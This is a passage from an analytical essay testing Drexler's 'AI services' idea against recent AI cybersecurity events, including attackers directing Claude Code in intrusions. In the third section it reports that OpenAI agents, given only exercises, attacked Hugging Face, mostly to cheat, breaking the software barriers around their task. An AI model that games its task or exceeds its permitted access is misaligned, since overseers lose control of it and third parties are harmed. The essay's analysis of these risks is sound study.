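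Drexler restates the argument in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, and applies it to today's "agentic" systems, which the essay says mostly organise work on assigned tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. Drexler compares large AI projects to human organisations. Some systems propose plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out limited jobs or check the results. Anthropic's work on open-source software, split among Claude, outside firms and maintainers, looks much like this.

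This is a good defence of the word "service", but it applies equally well to attackers. The GTG-1002 hackers chose the targets and gave Claude limited jobs. The PaperCut operator gave the agents one product to attack and a list of countries to avoid. Both cases fit Drexler's expectation that people will delegate fast tactical decisions and keep the strategic ones. If these agents count as services, then services were available for attack as well as defence. This is consistent with Drexler's general theory, which lists help for bad actors among the risks of AI services, but it weakens the hope that defenders will have time to prepare unopposed.

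Limiting an agent's task may also fail to limit what the agent does. OpenAI had assigned its agents only a set of exercises when they attacked Hugging Face, most often to find a way to cheat. Drexler argues in a later essay that bounded tasks don't naturally lead AI systems to seek resources or protect themselves, though he also counts cheating on a badly specified task as a real engineering risk. He could fairly object that OpenAI's test was poorly bounded, but the bounds on a service are only as strong as the software barriers around it, which a capable agent may be able to break.

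### One model on both sides

The most serious objection is that narrow services and autonomous agents arrived together. Drexler expected broad ability to grow out of many separate services. With language models, the general ability came first, and engineers then built narrow tools around it. Virtualization Review's *AIxCC Find and Fix Flaws in Software Automatically* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4 among the main models of both Trail of Bits and Theori, so the same general model ran in both a tightly structured system and an agent-led one.

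Attackers could get the same technology almost immediately. Zhang and colleagues tested an August 2025 version of Claude Code as a repair tool, and GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to break into companies in September 2025.

Anthropic says it didn't specifically train Mythos Preview for hacking. According to Carlini and colleagues, general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made the model better at both patching and exploiting. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into parts of an exploit and combine those parts into a complete attack.

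There was still a gap between the two skills for a while. In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and Mythos Preview appeared the next month. For well-protected software such as browsers, the gap may have begun with Big Sleep's first find in October 2024 and lasted about 18 months. Defenders used little of that time, because AI bug-finding became routine only in spring 2026, just as the gap was closing.

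Developers can still give defenders a lead by choosing who gets a model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Defenders went first in that case only because the company decided to hold the model back, which fits the claim that they "readily could" go first much better than the claim that they "will".

Drexler also suggests how defenders could gain a more lasting advantage. In his 2019 argument he cites seL4, an operating-system core with mathematical proofs of its security, and in the later essay he expects AI to write programs together with proofs that a computer can check. Such proofs would give defenders a reliable way to test repairs, which they now lack. A proof that the badge program never writes past its 20-letter space would rule out every attack that uses an overlong name, including ones nobody has thought of, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who logs in with the administrator's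 password.

### Would other fields follow the same order?

Software is an unusually easy place for AI to learn and search because a model can run a program thousands of times, failed attempts have almost no consequences, and many results take seconds to check. Finding flaws also helps both attackers and defenders, which isn't true of every defensive skill.

Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, predicts that AI will soon find a great many vulnerabilities in systems of rules other than software. Tax law could be one. An AI that finds a possible tax loophole can't confirm it by running a test, as it can when a bug crashes a program. A court may take years to decide whether the loophole is real, and a legislature may take even longer to close it, but taxpayers can start using it at once. If automatic checks are the main reason AI bug-finding matured early, governments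 will probably have less of a head start on loopholes than software maintainers had on bugs.

Some other fields fit Drexler's account better. Translation, image recognition and speech recognition were widely used services by 2019, long before general agents could complete day-long tasks. But improving a translator doesn't automatically improve attacks on translation, so these cases show only that narrow tools can come first, not that defenders benefit.

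Adding more fields may not settle the question either. When each field had its own specialised AI, the order in which services and agents arrived in one field was fairly independent of the order in another. Now the same few general models drive progress in many fields at once, so if services and agents arrive together in ten fields, those ten cases may count as only one piece of evidence.
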